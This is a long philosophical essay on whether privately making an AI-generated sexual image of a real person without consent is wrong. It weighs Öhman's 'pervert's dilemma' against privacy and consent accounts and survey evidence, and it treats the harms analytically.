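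The evidence from these studies is thin, but most of it goes against the hypothesis. Seven of the ten makers in the Australian interviews had also misused real intimate images, so fakes had not replaced real ones for them. However, they might have misused more real images without the fakes. All ten also shared their pictures, so they are a poor guide to people who keep theirs private. Louis said that sharing a real picture of a woman was a "trophy", while a fake let him show off his skill. If this is typical, fakes would be a poor substitute for real images.

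Several of the other makers seem to have started making fakes without much forethought. Malik was surprised at how simple it was, and Luca searched on Google, picked a site and uploaded a picture. People like them may have done nothing at all if they hadn't made a fake, in which case there was no worse conduct to prevent.

One of Le and Döring's posters said he had stopped watching ordinary pornography and now used fakes of his friends, which he called addictive. This substitution is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts, because he switched from performers, many of whom had presumably agreed to appear, to images of people who had not agreed to anything.

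None of this refutes the hypothesis. The same people make fakes and misuse real images, but that may be because some people are inclined to do both. It doesn't show what any of them would have done without the tools. A better test would compare places where the tools became available at different times, and see whether secret filming and the sharing of real images fell as they did.

Even a favourable result might not justify making a picture of the colleague. AI can also produce pornography that doesn't resemble any real person (Döring and Le, 2026). If the user only needs an outlet, an invented woman might work just as well, with no risk to anyone's reputation. The hypothesis would support using the colleague's photograph only if no substitute would work and having the picture made the user less preoccupied with her. The picture might well make the user more preoccupied with her.

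## Whether making a private image differs from having a sexual fantasy

Suppose the user puts the holiday photograph away and imagines the colleague naked instead. She hasn't agreed to that either, and what the user imagines may be much like the picture an AI system would have made. Yet hardly anyone thinks that people need permission to fantasize about someone. If the user may imagine her naked, why should it be wrong to make a picture that nobody else will see?

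Öhman calls this puzzle the *pervert's dilemma*. It consists of three claims, each of which sounds right:

1. Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent is normally permissible.
3. If nobody can share the deepfake and the person can never discover it, making it does not differ from having the fantasy in any morally relevant way.

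These claims can't all be true. If making the video in Öhman's case is wrong and having the fantasy isn't, there must be a morally relevant difference between them, but according to the third claim there is none.

The second claim includes the word "normally" because many people find some fantasies objectionable, such as detailed fantasies of rape. These fantasies don't affect the puzzle, which is why a scene that nobody would mind as a fantasy should become wrong when it is made into a video.

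The legal philosopher John Danaher discusses the puzzle in *Deepfakes and Sexual Fantasies* (2020), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He dislikes the name "the pervert's dilemma" because "pervert" suggests that only people with dubious tastes have a problem, when the puzzle arises for anyone who has fantasised about a person they know. He would have preferred something neutral, such as "the fantasiser's dilemma".

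We can escape it by condemning both the fantasy and the video, permitting both, or finding a difference between them.

### Condemning both or permitting both

Someone who condemns both the private image and the fantasy has to hold that a thought can be wrong even if it never leads to anything. The philosopher George Sher rejects that idea in *A Wild West of the Mind* (2021), which argues that no thought is morally off limits, however biased the belief or vile the fantasy, as long as the person doesn't act on it.

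Many people disagree with Sher about fantasies of rape and murder, and Director (2022) takes their side in *The Sheriff in Our Minds*. One of Director's objections is that a thought can harm someone who never feels the harm. This resembles Nagel's point about the man whose friends ridicule him behind his back, but those friends talk to one another. It is harder to see how a scene that stays in the user's head makes the colleague's life worse.

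*Risky Thoughts* (Swenson, 2023) presents a different objection, that some thoughts are wrong because they create too great a risk of bad outcomes outside the mind. This is plausible for a man who spends every evening rehearsing an assault in his head. It might also apply to a manager who daydreams about a colleague for months and stops taking her seriously at work. But most people have had a sexual daydream about somebody without treating that person any worse.

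Some philosophers hold that a sexist or racist belief about a person can by itself wrong that person. Bratu's *How (Not) To Wrong Others with Our Thoughts* challenges this view on liberal grounds. Even if beliefs can wrong people, a user can imagine a colleague naked without believing anything false or demeaning about her.

Sher's critics therefore give little reason to condemn ordinary fantasies. But Sher's view doesn't exempt B, because it exempts thoughts only while people don't act on them, and making a video is an act. We may judge B's conduct, then, but that doesn't settle whether it was wrong, since many acts are innocent.

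Condemning both the fantasy and the image wouldn't fully solve the puzzle. *The Wrong of Explicit Simulated Depictions* (2024), an essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, leaves open whether imagining someone sexually is wrong, but maintains that if it is, it is surely less wrong than making an explicit fake. Most people who condemn both would presumably agree, and they would then have to explain why the fake is worse.

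Permitting both the fantasy and the private image is simpler. Öhman accepts that anyone who sees nothing wrong in B's conduct has no dilemma to solve, and Story and Jenkins come close to that position. *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn* (Räsänen, 2026) reports that they find private making and viewing worrying but suggest that it may not be inherently a pro tanto wrong.

FIPA's *Addressing deepfake porn doesn't require new criminal laws*, an opinion piece from a Canadian privacy association, defends deepfakes partly by appealing to the social value of sexual fantasy. The defence is meant to cover both making and sharing them, but it is much weaker for sharing, because a man can fantasise about a colleague without sending anything to his friends. Someone could also accept the piece's main argument, which is against new criminal laws, and still think that B wrongs A.

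Anyone who thinks both the fantasy and the private image are permissible also has to explain why making the image feels wrong if it isn't. That would be easier if the feeling came from our experience of real deepfakes, which get shared or leaked.

### Comparing the video with drawings, diaries and collages

The remaining option is to find a difference between the fantasy and the video. Four candidates come up repeatedly: the video is a lasting object outside the mind, it looks real, people could share it, and it uses the depicted person's own photographs or footage. These features are hard to assess by comparing a fantasy directly with a video, because the video has nearly all of them. Intermediate cases have only some, which makes it easier to assess each feature separately.

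| What the person makes or imagines | Lasting object | Looks real | Others could see it | Uses A's photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unusually vivid fantasy | No | To the person imagining it | No | No |
| A diary entry or a written story | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A drawing from memory | Yes | Seldom | Yes | No |
| A collage with A's face pasted on a nude | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The video in Öhman's case | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
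| A fake nude made from a holiday photograph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An image file usually lasts longer than a fantasy, but not always. People can return to the same fantasy for twenty years, and a file can delete itself after one viewing. If lasting were what mattered, a self-deleting video would be no worse than a daydream, and a man who drew his colleague naked would no longer be at fault once he burned the page.

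A diary is an even harder case for this proposal. Someone who writes "I dreamt about Anna again" has made a lasting record of a sexual thought about a real person, and few people would say that Anna has grounds to complain. If that record is harmless, it isn't clear why a private image should be wrong merely because it lasts.

Öhman rejects the argument that making a video differs from fantasising because it takes effort, and so shows more determination than letting one's mind wander. An elaborate fantasy can take effort too, and we would object no less to the video if it took a single click. Deliberateness doesn't distinguish the two either, because people also fantasise on purpose.

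The Prindle Institute essay compares an explicit fake with a painted nude. Both may be made without the subject's consent and may become public, but the fake seems worse, which the essay attributes to believability. Viewers know that a painter may have invented the scene, but they are more likely to believe something that looks like a recording.

That is a good reason to fear a fake nude in a workplace group chat. In Öhman's case, nobody will mistake the video for a real one, because the only viewer is B, who made it.

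A realistic image may give B something closer to the experience of seeing A, but that can't be what makes it morally different from a fantasy. People differ a great deal in how vividly they can picture things, and if vividness made the difference, someone whose mental images were as sharp as film would wrong people by having fantasies that the rest of us may have freely. The colleague might also hate a chatbot's thirty-page story about her seducing the user more than a blurry fake nude, since the story gives her desires and dialogue as well as a body.

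**The possibility of sharing.** The most natural answer is that an image can be shared or stolen from the user's phone, and a fantasy can't. This fits real cases well. Someone could describe a fantasy to a friend, but a description is less embarrassing to Anna than a convincing picture and harder to pass on intact. A diary lies somewhere in between. Somebody could read it aloud, but it would reveal at least as much about the writer as about Anna.

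Danaher thinks a large part of what makes deepfakes wrong is that turning a fantasy into a file produces something people can easily copy and use as a weapon. Danaher therefore doubts Öhman's suggestion that being material makes no moral difference. Öhman's stipulations remove this danger, but Danaher replies that no real technology meets them. Danaher is unsure what to think of a technology that did, but might find deepfakes less troubling without the major harms. Danaher thinks debating such a technology may reveal something about our moral beliefs but has limited relevance to the real world.

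Danaher is right that nobody should write rules for an AI system as if its pictures could never leak. But the case is less remote than the reply suggests. Someone could run an open-weight model on a laptop with no internet connection, watch the video alone and wipe the disk an hour later. Somebody might still walk in, but if that small risk is the only objection, we should object to this hardly more than to the burnt drawing. People who still object strongly need a reason that doesn't depend on anyone else seeing the video.

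**Use of the person's photograph.** B needs footage of A, while someone who only fantasizes apparently needs nothing from A. Öhman minimizes this difference because imagination also draws on what a person has seen, much as a deep-learning program draws on the pictures it receives.

Benn answers that a photograph has a material connection to the person in it as well as a resemblance, because it records light from that person at a particular moment. That is why people treasure a photograph of someone they love even when it tells them nothing new. Susan Sontag, whom Benn quotes, thought we would prefer a faded, barely legible photograph of Shakespeare to a splendid painted portrait.

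An image does not seem to depict someone just because it resembles them. Benn borrows Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and hasn't depicted him. A deepfake resembles a person because it was made from photographs of them, and Benn argues that editing the photographs doesn't remove that connection. But the connection can be too weak. If somebody uses one pixel of your photograph to set the skin colour in a pornographic image of someone else, the image probably isn't of you in any sense that matters.

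Unlike the other candidates, this explains why many people would find a collage with the colleague's face pasted onto a magazine nude more disturbing than a skilful drawing from memory. The collage is crude and fools nobody, but it includes her actual face.

But using a photograph does not by itself distinguish making an image from having a fantasy. Suppose the user looks at the unaltered holiday photograph while fantasising about the colleague. The photograph has the same connection to her, yet this still seems to be a fantasy with a visual aid. A picture can also be troubling even if no photograph of her was used to make it. If an artist drew a nude of her from memory that nobody could tell from a photograph, she would probably still be troubled by it. Benn agrees that a wholly synthetic image can be objectionable if its maker intends it to be recognisable as a particular person.

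Benn holds that making a sexual image of someone requires their consent, just as taking a sexual photograph does. To distinguish this from fantasy, Benn has to explain why imagining the same scene does not require consent, even though the imagined person is recognisable and the fantasy may draw on a real memory of them.

The differences might together be enough to separate the two morally, even if none is enough alone. The Prindle Institute essay relies on a combination of missing consent, shareability and believability. But combining the differences helps less in Öhman's case, where nobody else can see the image, because an image's permanence and realism are worrying mainly when other people might see it. The use of the photograph is the only difference whose importance doesn't obviously depend on an audience.

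### Öhman's answer

Öhman solves the puzzle using the *method of levels of abstraction*, taken from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. A level of abstraction is a choice of which features of a thing to consider. A high level leaves out more detail than a low one.

Floridi gives the example of a hospital that has become a school. It is still the same building for someone who wants directions, because its location hasn't changed, but not for someone who wants to know what goes on inside, because its function has. Neither answer is more correct in general, but someone with a broken leg needs the answer based on function.

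Öhman applies this to the dilemma in three steps:

1. At a high level of abstraction, we see only two individuals, A and B. B's video does nothing to A that a fantasy would not do, so the two are equally permissible.
2. At a lower level, we also see who makes such videos, who appears in them and what part they play in society. Men make them mostly of women, and the practice as a whole helps to reduce women to sexual objects.
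3. Sexual fantasy as such has no comparable role. Particular fantasies may reflect sexism, but men and women of every kind have them, and the habit of fantasising does not depend on inequality.

The dilemma's third claim is therefore true at the high level and false at the low level. Öhman thinks the low level is the right one for this question, and that B makes us uneasy because we can't help seeing the video in its social setting.

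Evidence suggests that the practice is heavily gendered, at least where people publish the results. Benn cites a 2019 report by the security company Deeptrace, which found that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99% of those put women's faces on performers' bodies. However, Brigham and colleagues mention a survey in which men were more likely than women to say that someone had made or shared sexual fakes of them. Neither kind of evidence covers images that people keep to themselves and that nobody discovers.

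Even if Öhman is right about the practice, it is unclear whether B has a reason to stop. Öhman compares deepfakes to a heap of sand, which is still a heap after someone removes a grain. In the same way, the practice would be just as harmful without any one video. Öhman concludes that the practice is impermissible but the isolated act is as permissible as a fantasy, so B could accept both conclusions and carry on.

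One reply is that people who take part in a harmful practice share responsibility for it even if their own contribution makes no difference. That is plausible for someone who pays a nudify service, since the money helps keep it running, or who posts requests on a forum where others come to see such requests as normal. B does neither, and nobody will ever know about the video, so it can't encourage anyone or change what people consider acceptable. If B contributes at all, it is only by doing the same kind of thing as the people who sustain the practice.

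The account also bases the wrong on what happens to women as a group, so it doesn't give A the personal complaint that Benn was looking for. A woman in another country who had never heard of A would have the same grievance against B.

Danaher objects that the solution repeats a familiar feminist critique of all pornography and has the same problems. Some pornography doesn't seem to harm or degrade anyone, and its social meaning can change, as producers of feminist pornography hope it will. The critique could also apply to the man with the notebook, who may have drawn his colleague under the influence of the same sexist ideas. Öhman replies that drawing women one has met is not, as far as Öhman knows, a common means of oppression, although it might be in another society. On this view, whether the man did something wrong may depend on the society he lives in, even if he burns the drawing.

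Danaher adds that deepfakes get their oppressive meaning largely from how people share them and use them as weapons, so it is hard to attribute that meaning to a deepfake that nobody can share.

### The rich, powerful man

Öhman expects us to mind a pornographic deepfake of the actress Jennifer Lawrence more than one of George W. Bush, even if both are private and serve someone's sexual pleasure. Lawrence and Bush each have an interest in such a video not being made, but Öhman thinks Bush's interest is less legitimate because mocking rich and powerful men is arguably not a problem for society.

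It is strange to call a video mockery when its maker watches it alone for pleasure. Lawrence is also rich and famous, so the contrast has to rest on gender. Räsänen points out an awkward consequence of a similar proposal. If pornographic deepfakes are wrong because they reinforce gender inequality, then it is wrong to make them of women but not of men.

This is hard to accept when the man is not a former president. Suppose a female company director secretly makes a sexual video of a young male cleaner, who would be mortified if he knew. A theory that compares only the positions of men and women in society gives little reason to object on his behalf. A theory about power in general would do better, since she has power over his job, but it would also have to explain how making the video exercises that power when he will never know of it.

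Gender seems to affect how seriously people take these cases. *Celebrity status, sex, and variation in psychopathy* (Fido, Rao and Harper, 2022) reports two British studies. In the first, 290 people read about someone who makes pornographic fakes of an attractive person and shares them with friends. They rated the conduct about half a point more criminal on a seven-point scale when the victim was a woman. But the average across all victims was about 5.5, so they took the male cases seriously too. These ratings support the view that inequality adds to the wrong better than they support the view that inequality is the only thing that makes it wrong.

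Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, gives a fuller account of why gender matters. Mahr argues that a sexual deepfake is often meant to assert power over the woman in it by making her appear however the maker wants, and that whether viewers believe the fake is secondary. Mahr calls this assertion of power "visual coercion" and places it in a long history of images that treat women as things for men to look at.

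Mahr's clearest example is DeepNude, a defunct app that produced a fake nude from a photograph of a woman. Its developers expected male customers who wanted pictures of women, so they trained it only on images of women's bodies, and it could not realistically undress a man. This makes Öhman's point about society much more concrete, because the inequality is visible in the tool. Someone who uses such an app to undress a colleague is using a tool that its makers designed to do this to women.

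Mahr also focuses more on the individual woman than Öhman does. For Mahr, the woman depicted loses control over how she appears, and wealth or office doesn't protect her. Mahr mentions fakes of Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, and Kamala Harris, the former American vice president, as attempts to discredit women in public life. This helps answer the objection about powerful people, since a sexual fake can attack a powerful woman by invoking an old prejudice that has no close equivalent for a powerful man.

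But most of this depends on someone seeing the image or knowing about it. Mahr treats making and circulating deepfakes together, and the harms in the article include humiliation, threats, lost jobs and withdrawal from public life. The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub received a flood of abuse and rape threats after people circulated a fake video of her in 2018. B's video can do none of this to A. Coercion usually involves making people do something or making them afraid, and the video does neither to A.

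The maker's attitude does carry over, the sense of being entitled to see a woman naked whether she likes it or not. Someone might say that this attitude alone wrongs her, but the user could have the same attitude while daydreaming. To condemn the video but not the daydream, they would also have to argue that acting on the attitude, even in secret, is worse than having it.

### What people say when researchers ask

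The dilemma matters much less if most people don't share Öhman's intuition about B. The closest test is the survey by Brigham and colleagues, in which 82% of respondents objected to a partner's secret sexual video.

The researchers wrote 18 short scenarios by combining two kinds of maker (a partner or a stranger), three kinds of content (a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something) and three motives (harm, entertainment or sexual pleasure). Each of the 315 respondents judged three scenarios chosen at random, so about 52 people judged each one. With a sample that small, the 82% could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction, which would still leave a large majority.

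For each scenario, respondents rated several things someone might do with the video. The figures below are medians across all 18 scenarios, which cover sport and speech as well as sexual deepfakes.

| Conduct | Median share calling it somewhat or totally unacceptable |
|---|---|
| Making the video | 89.5% |
| Sharing it privately | 94.4% |
| Sharing it publicly | 94.4% |
| Seeking it out | 52.8% |

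The small gap between how respondents judged making and sharing the video seems to support Öhman, since it suggests that most of the objection arises before anyone else sees it. Respondents weren't simply prudish, either. Of the 154 people who judged a fake sexual video made secretly by a partner, none found it totally acceptable, but 116 found it totally acceptable for partners to make real intimate images together by agreement.

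More surprisingly, respondents were much more tolerant of someone who looks for such a video than of someone who makes one, even when the videos were sexual. Perhaps they thought the damage was already done. Or perhaps they judge producing an image more harshly than wanting to see it, which would be some evidence that people ordinarily see a moral difference between making and desiring.

Other answers make that distinction less clear. Respondents usually objected much less to sport videos than to sexual ones, but the gap narrowed sharply when the maker wanted the video for sexual pleasure. One wrote of a stranger's video that "it just grosses me out, even if it's just sports". Nothing in the footage would be sexual, so this person must have been reacting to the maker's interest in them, which someone who only fantasized could also have. Another respondent compared a stranger's sexual video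 with fantasy, writing and drawing. They would prefer that the stranger didn't make it, but wrote that "I can't stop them from fantasizing about me in their own head".

The scenarios also differed from Öhman's case in that the videos could leak, so some of the 82% may have been objecting to that risk. After lack of consent, the most common reason respondents gave for calling a video unacceptable was possible harm, including harm to reputation and what they called a violation of their bodies.

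The second study by Fido and colleagues gives stronger grounds for that suspicion. It asked 364 people in the UK to judge scenarios about a celebrity, a friend and a stranger, in which the maker either kept the fake for sexual use or shared it. In one, you secretly have feelings for Sarah, your best friend of nearly ten years, and put her face into pornographic scenes using pictures from social media. Respondents rated how criminal the conduct was and how much it harmed the victim, on scales from one to seven. For the friend, the averages were roughly as follows:

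| Use of the fake | Criminality | Harm to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Kept for the maker's own sexual use | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Shared with others | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Respondents rated the conduct about a point more criminal when it involved sharing, and they rated private use near the middle of the criminality scale. Many people think some wrongs should be legal, so these ratings are weak evidence of whether respondents thought private use was wrong.

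The harm ratings are more revealing, because they show that people don't reliably keep to the facts a scenario gives them. Respondents were asked, for instance, whether the maker's actions would frighten the victim. Nothing in the private scenario suggests that Sarah finds out about the video, and she can't be afraid of something she doesn't know about. Yet respondents rated the harm in that scenario at 5.4 out of 7. Many of them must have imagined her discovering the video, or else used the harm questions to say that the maker had done something bad.

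In their first study, Fido and colleagues asked another question that came closer to Öhman's stipulations. People rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to make a pornographic fake of an attractive acquaintance who didn't want a sexual relationship with them, if there were "absolutely no chance" of getting caught. The average was about 12, compared with about 2 for sharing such a fake. Most people apparently had little wish to make one even if they couldn't be caught, but some may have found the idea unappealing rather than wrong, and people can be tempted by things they consider wrong.

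Henry, Beard and Given also found in 2026 that people judge personal use less harshly than distribution.

The women interviewed in *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) rejected the idea that deepfakes could be harmless fun, largely because something made for fun can resurface years later. One had used an app with her boyfriend to make videos of themselves kissing and hugging. After they broke up and she married someone else, he sent the videos to her husband. She had taken part willingly but came to regret that the videos existed. Someone with that experience has good reason to doubt any promise that an image will stay private, and may be unable to accept Öhman's guarantees even for the sake of argument.

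A better test would randomly assign people to judge a fantasy, a burnt drawing, a collage or a deepfake of the same scene, and tell half of each group that discovery and sharing were impossible. It should also check whether they believed this guarantee. If the guarantee made the deepfake seem about as innocent as the fantasy, Danaher's doubts would be well founded, and most people's objection to private deepfakes would be about the risk of discovery or sharing. If people still condemned the deepfake and excused the fantasy, they would share the intuition that Öhman's dilemma depends on, and defenders of B would have to explain why so many people were mistaken.

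## Whether the wrong is a breach of privacy or of consent

Some victims of sexual deepfakes report feeling that other people have seen them naked. If the user with the holiday photograph has in some sense seen the colleague naked, he has invaded her privacy, like a man who watches her undress through a gap in the curtains, and he wrongs her even if she never notices. Privacy might also help with Öhman's dilemma, because someone who only fantasises about her sees nothing.

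Someone who uses AI to make a sexual image of a woman hasn't seen her naked, as the bioethicist Julian Koplin and Neera Bhatia, who works on health law, point out in The Conversation's *Why Deepfake Porn Harms Victims Even Though It's Not Really Them* (2026). The AI tool can put her face on footage of somebody else or generate a body from patterns in its training data. The result looks convincing because human bodies are roughly alike in the ways that matter for sexual imagery. Koplin and Bhatia think sexual privacy protects information that is particular to a person, such as identifying details of her body or the way she expresses herself sexually. Passing on details of someone's sexual history can violate her privacy, but saying that she probably has nipples can't, because anyone could guess that about anyone.

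They also have a practical reason to insist on this. Nudify apps sell the fantasy of access to a real person's body, and a fake does more damage if people believe it shows something true about her.

Koplin and Bhatia still condemn making sexual fakes in private. People have an interest in how others depict and see them, and a vivid picture may distort the viewer's idea of someone more than a fantasy would. Many people also find it devastating to learn that others look at such pictures of them. In Öhman's case, A never learns of the fake, so the only remaining objections are that it distorts B's view of A and that it involves what Koplin and Bhatia call disrespect.

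### Private subjects and false details

Danielle Citron, an American legal scholar, has a broader idea of sexual privacy that includes control over access to one's body and intimate life, and over how one presents oneself sexually. A fake sex video can therefore invade a woman's sexual privacy without showing any part of her real body, because it gives her a sexual identity she did not choose. Citron's idea fits what victims say better than the narrower one does. It is harder to apply to a video that only B sees, because a sexual identity depends largely on how other people see you, and B knows the video is false.

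Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, argues more directly that false information can breach privacy. Keren-Paz compares information to genes: if a gene is private, so are all its variants, called alleles. Likewise, if the size of a man's penis is private, publishing a figure for it breaches his privacy whether or not the figure is right. A woman's naked body is also private, so on this view every published picture of it, real or fake, breaches her privacy.

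Keren-Paz supports this with the case of a gay teenager from a conservative religious community whom somebody threatens to out. If privacy law covered only true statements, the teenager would have to discuss in court whether the statement was true. An anonymity order might keep his name out of the newspapers, but it would not keep the answer from his parents. If the law covered false statements too, he could say that the subject is nobody else's business without discussing whether the statement was true.

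Moosavian (2026) explains in *Saving 'Souls'?* that English courts already take roughly this approach. Under the tort of misuse of private information, judges ask whether information is private before considering whether it is true. In one case, a man published a false claim that a chief executive had a brain tumour. The executive lost privacy because he had to tell the company's board and clients about his actual health to correct the claim. No deepfake case has yet reached the courts under this tort, though Moosavian thinks the tort could cover deepfakes.

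The matter is less settled in moral philosophy. Lundgren (2025), in *Can Deepfakes Violate an Individual’s Moral Right to Privacy?*, calls it "highly contentious" whether spreading or using false information can violate a moral right to privacy.

The examples from law are persuasive, but they all involve an audience. The teenager faces unwelcome questions from parents and the executive faces them from a board, but A will never have to answer questions about B's video. The gene comparison may also apply less well here because B knows the video is a fake. Keren-Paz is "not certain" that the comparison extends to fakes that viewers recognise as fakes, and the viewer of a private deepfake always knows it is fake.

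### The exception for self-use

Keren-Paz would make people liable for making, distributing, hosting or viewing intimate fakes, but would exempt those who make one for their own use. The exemption rests partly on the idea that the maker crosses no clear physical boundary. Someone who hacks a woman's phone or photographs up her skirt gets at something she had closed off, whereas someone who imagines her naked does not. Keren-Paz places drawing her or generating a picture of her between the two, but closer to imagination for legal purposes.

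The other reason is that regulating private fakes would interfere with the maker's own privacy, sexual autonomy and freedom of expression, since a private fake expresses a sexual fantasy, usually at home. Keren-Paz adds that nobody can reasonably expect others not to have sexual fantasies about them, or not to masturbate to those fantasies. Keren-Paz sees no reason to permit masturbating to a fantasy but not making a picture of it. On this view, the fantasy becomes wrong when the person who has it communicates it to its subject or to anyone else.

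One limit on the exception is that the maker should be liable if the picture gets out, even by accident, and arguably even if a third party caused the leak. Keren-Paz borrows this from an old English rule about reservoirs, under which someone who keeps on their land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes must pay when it does. On this view, the user with the holiday photograph may make the picture but is liable if it leaks.

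There is also "much to support" liability if the depicted person learns that the picture exists, even if nobody else has seen it. The man on Reddit who wondered whether to apologise to the woman whose face he had used might therefore make himself liable by confessing, even though he would not have been liable if he had kept quiet. Keren-Paz might accept this, having suggested that victims can have an interest in not knowing. But it means that a maker could avoid liability by hiding what he did.

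The exception is also hard to defend by saying that a video kept secret does no harm. Keren-Paz grants that a sexual assault on an unconscious woman clearly wrongs her, though the harm may begin only when the police tell her about it. The exception must therefore depend on B's crossing no boundary. Yet Keren-Paz also holds that looking at an intimate fake someone else made breaches the depicted person's privacy. If a stranger who looks at B's video intrudes on A, it is not obvious why B doesn't. The best answer is probably that a stranger can look only after the video has been shared, and so takes part in exposing A. Clare McGlynn and Rüya Tuna Toparlak, whom Keren-Paz cites as opponents, reject the exception altogether and hold that creating a deepfake is wrong "regardless of victim knowledge or online distribution".

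### A tool that predicts her body accurately

Koplin and Bhatia's argument depends on AI tools being unable to work out from ordinary photographs what a person looks like undressed. Suppose somebody builds a tool that does this and is usually right.

A picture can be accurate without revealing anything. If one woman in ten has a surgical scar that a swimsuit hides, a tool that draws such a scar at random on one picture in ten will sometimes be right. But the user learns nothing from it, because the chance that the colleague has the scar is still 10% whatever the picture shows.

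Now suppose the tool can infer scars from slight clues in how people stand. It draws one for 90% of the women who have it and, by mistake, for 10% of those who don't. Among 1,000 women, it would draw scars on 90 of the 100 who have one and on 90 of the 900 who do not. If the colleague's picture shows a scar, the chance that she has one is now:

90 / (90 + 90) = 50%

If a tool accurately shows what a woman's body looks like under her clothes, the user learns something particular to her that she had kept covered. By Koplin and Bhatia's standard, that looks like a breach of privacy, and a more accurate tool would make the breach worse. Their conclusion therefore applies only to tools that invent the body.

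The tool's accuracy doesn't affect Keren-Paz's main claim, which covers a fake "identical to the plaintiff's body" as well as one that looks nothing like it. But it makes the exception for self-use harder to defend, because a user who can reliably find out what the colleague looks like naked gets much of what a voyeur gets. One could reply that drawing conclusions from what people show us is not an intrusion. A doctor on a bus, for example, may notice from a stranger's walk that he is ill without doing anything wrong. But the doctor couldn't help noticing, whereas running someone's photographs through a tool to find out what is under her clothes is a deliberate search, more like going through her rubbish.

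Suppose the tool gets the colleague's body entirely wrong, giving her a figure and a tattoo that she does not have. She would still object to the picture after learning this, but her objection can't be that it revealed her body. An accurate picture may wrong her in an additional way.

Benn reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. If the original photograph was public and not sexual, using it does not intrude on the person's actual affairs, and the resulting picture only simulates a violation of privacy. Benn adds that whether a loss of privacy is a violation depends on consent. We lose some privacy whenever a lover sees us undressed, but this violates our privacy only if we did not agree to it.

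This is true, but it doesn't show that consent matters where no privacy is lost. Taking a car wrongs its owner only if the owner hasn't consented, yet nobody needs the owner's consent to look at the car. Benn needs a separate reason to think that making a sexual fake requires consent.

### Benn's argument, step by step

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Consenting to a sexual act is not consenting to an image of it. Making a sexual image of someone requires consent of its own.
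2. An image can be "of" a person because it resembles them or because it has a material link to them, as a photograph does.
3. Both connections can survive when somebody alters the photograph.
4. Adding sexual content to an ordinary image, or putting it in a sexual context, can turn it into pornography.
5. So whoever makes pornography from a person's likeness or photograph needs that person's consent, and wrongs them by making it without.

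The wrong takes place when the user makes the picture, even if nobody else sees it. If the argument is sound, both B and the user are in the wrong.

Whether an act is wrong is a separate question from whether it is wrong to make an image of it. In Benn's main example, a host hides a camera in a holiday flat and records a couple having sex. The couple agreed to have sex with each other and did nothing wrong, but the host wrongs them by recording it. Conversely, it can be right to photograph a war crime.

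Using a hidden camera is clearly wrong, but it also intrudes on a private scene, which Benn says a deepfake does not do. Someone who thinks the intrusion explains the wrong can agree about the camera and deny that anything follows about deepfakes.

A better example would be a sexual or nude photograph that shows the person who takes it nothing new. Suppose a woman poses nude for a drawing class on condition that nobody takes photographs. A student secretly takes one and never shows it to anyone. The student had already seen everything in the photograph with her permission, but most of us would still say that the student wronged her. This is good but inconclusive support for Benn, because the model set a condition and might not have undressed without it, while the colleague set no condition when she posted her holiday pictures. The colleague might answer that it never occurred to her that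 she had to.

Benn says a photograph of someone's feet, or of their body from the neck down, is still a photograph of that person because of its material link to them, even if it doesn't identify them to anyone. Other kinds of recordings have such a link too, so the argument extends easily to a voice cloned from someone's voicemail greeting.

The link can't be just any causal connection. Reviewers of Benn's paper suggested two counterexamples. A photographer helps to cause a photograph as much as the person in front of the camera does, but the photograph isn't of the photographer. Suppose, too, that someone leaves a smeared handprint in the wet paint on a fence, and the fence's owner later uses the handprint in a pornographic image. It would be strange if the owner needed that person's consent.

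Benn leaves these cases open, but says that the people in them might understandably object. A parent who posts photographs of a playroom would be horrified to find them used as backgrounds for child abuse imagery. That is surely right, but people can understandably object to many things that don't require their permission. For example, a cook may hate to hear that her recipe was served at a fascist dinner, even though the fascists didn't need her consent to use it.

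Resemblance alone doesn't make an image a depiction of someone either, as the ant that traced Churchill's face shows. If one identical twin makes a pornographic film of herself, the other may well be upset, because people will think she is the one in it. But the film isn't of her, and the twin who made it can reasonably say she had a right to make it.

A lookalike that a user makes on purpose is a harder case. Suppose the user uploads no photograph but describes the colleague's features, adjusting the description until the generated woman could pass for her. Unlike the ant, the user knows her and means the picture to be of her. Benn finds such pictures objectionable, but in a note leaves open whether the intention is enough without a photograph. It would be very strange if intention were not enough, because the user could then avoid wronging the colleague by describing her instead of uploading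 a photograph.

But if resemblance and intention are enough, then a user who chooses an ordinary pornographic film because the performer looks like the colleague seems guilty too. The user did not make that film, so Benn's argument doesn't strictly apply. The user may take the same pleasure in it, however, and few people would say the colleague's consent was needed.

Lawyers judge lookalike cases by what an audience would think. An English court dismissed a defamation claim by a woman who resembled the model in a pornographic advertisement. Keren-Paz thinks fakes of invented women are different, because the model in that case was real and had agreed to appear. Keren-Paz would hold the publisher of such a fake liable to any real woman viewers could reasonably think it shows, whatever the publisher intended. This protects people from mistaken identity, which can't happen if only the maker sees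 the fake.

Benn's case for the third step is largely historical. Victorian portrait studios routinely removed freckles and slimmed waists, and photographers were already combining negatives in the 1850s. A phone can now apply a filter before it takes the picture, so no unaltered original exists. Somebody who puts a filter on a pornographic photograph of you still needs your consent. Benn infers that no line between photographs and altered images is sharp enough to justify a moral distinction between them.

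There can be a real difference between two things without a sharp line, as with stubble and a beard. Crippen, in *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes*, holds that deepfakes are not photographic, even though people make them by manipulating recordings. The filter example also differs from the holiday photograph because a filter only changes how the sexual part of an image looks, while a nudify tool keeps the colleague's face and the beach, which were innocent, and invents the sexual part. The original photograph did not require sexual consent, so the altered picture could not inherit that requirement from it.

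Benn's concession that a single borrowed pixel is too weak a link matters because image generators learn from enormous numbers of photographs of real people. If any link were enough, Benn notes, everyone whose pictures were in the training data could object to any pornography the generator produced. That would include pictures of the invented woman the user might have settled for instead of the colleague.

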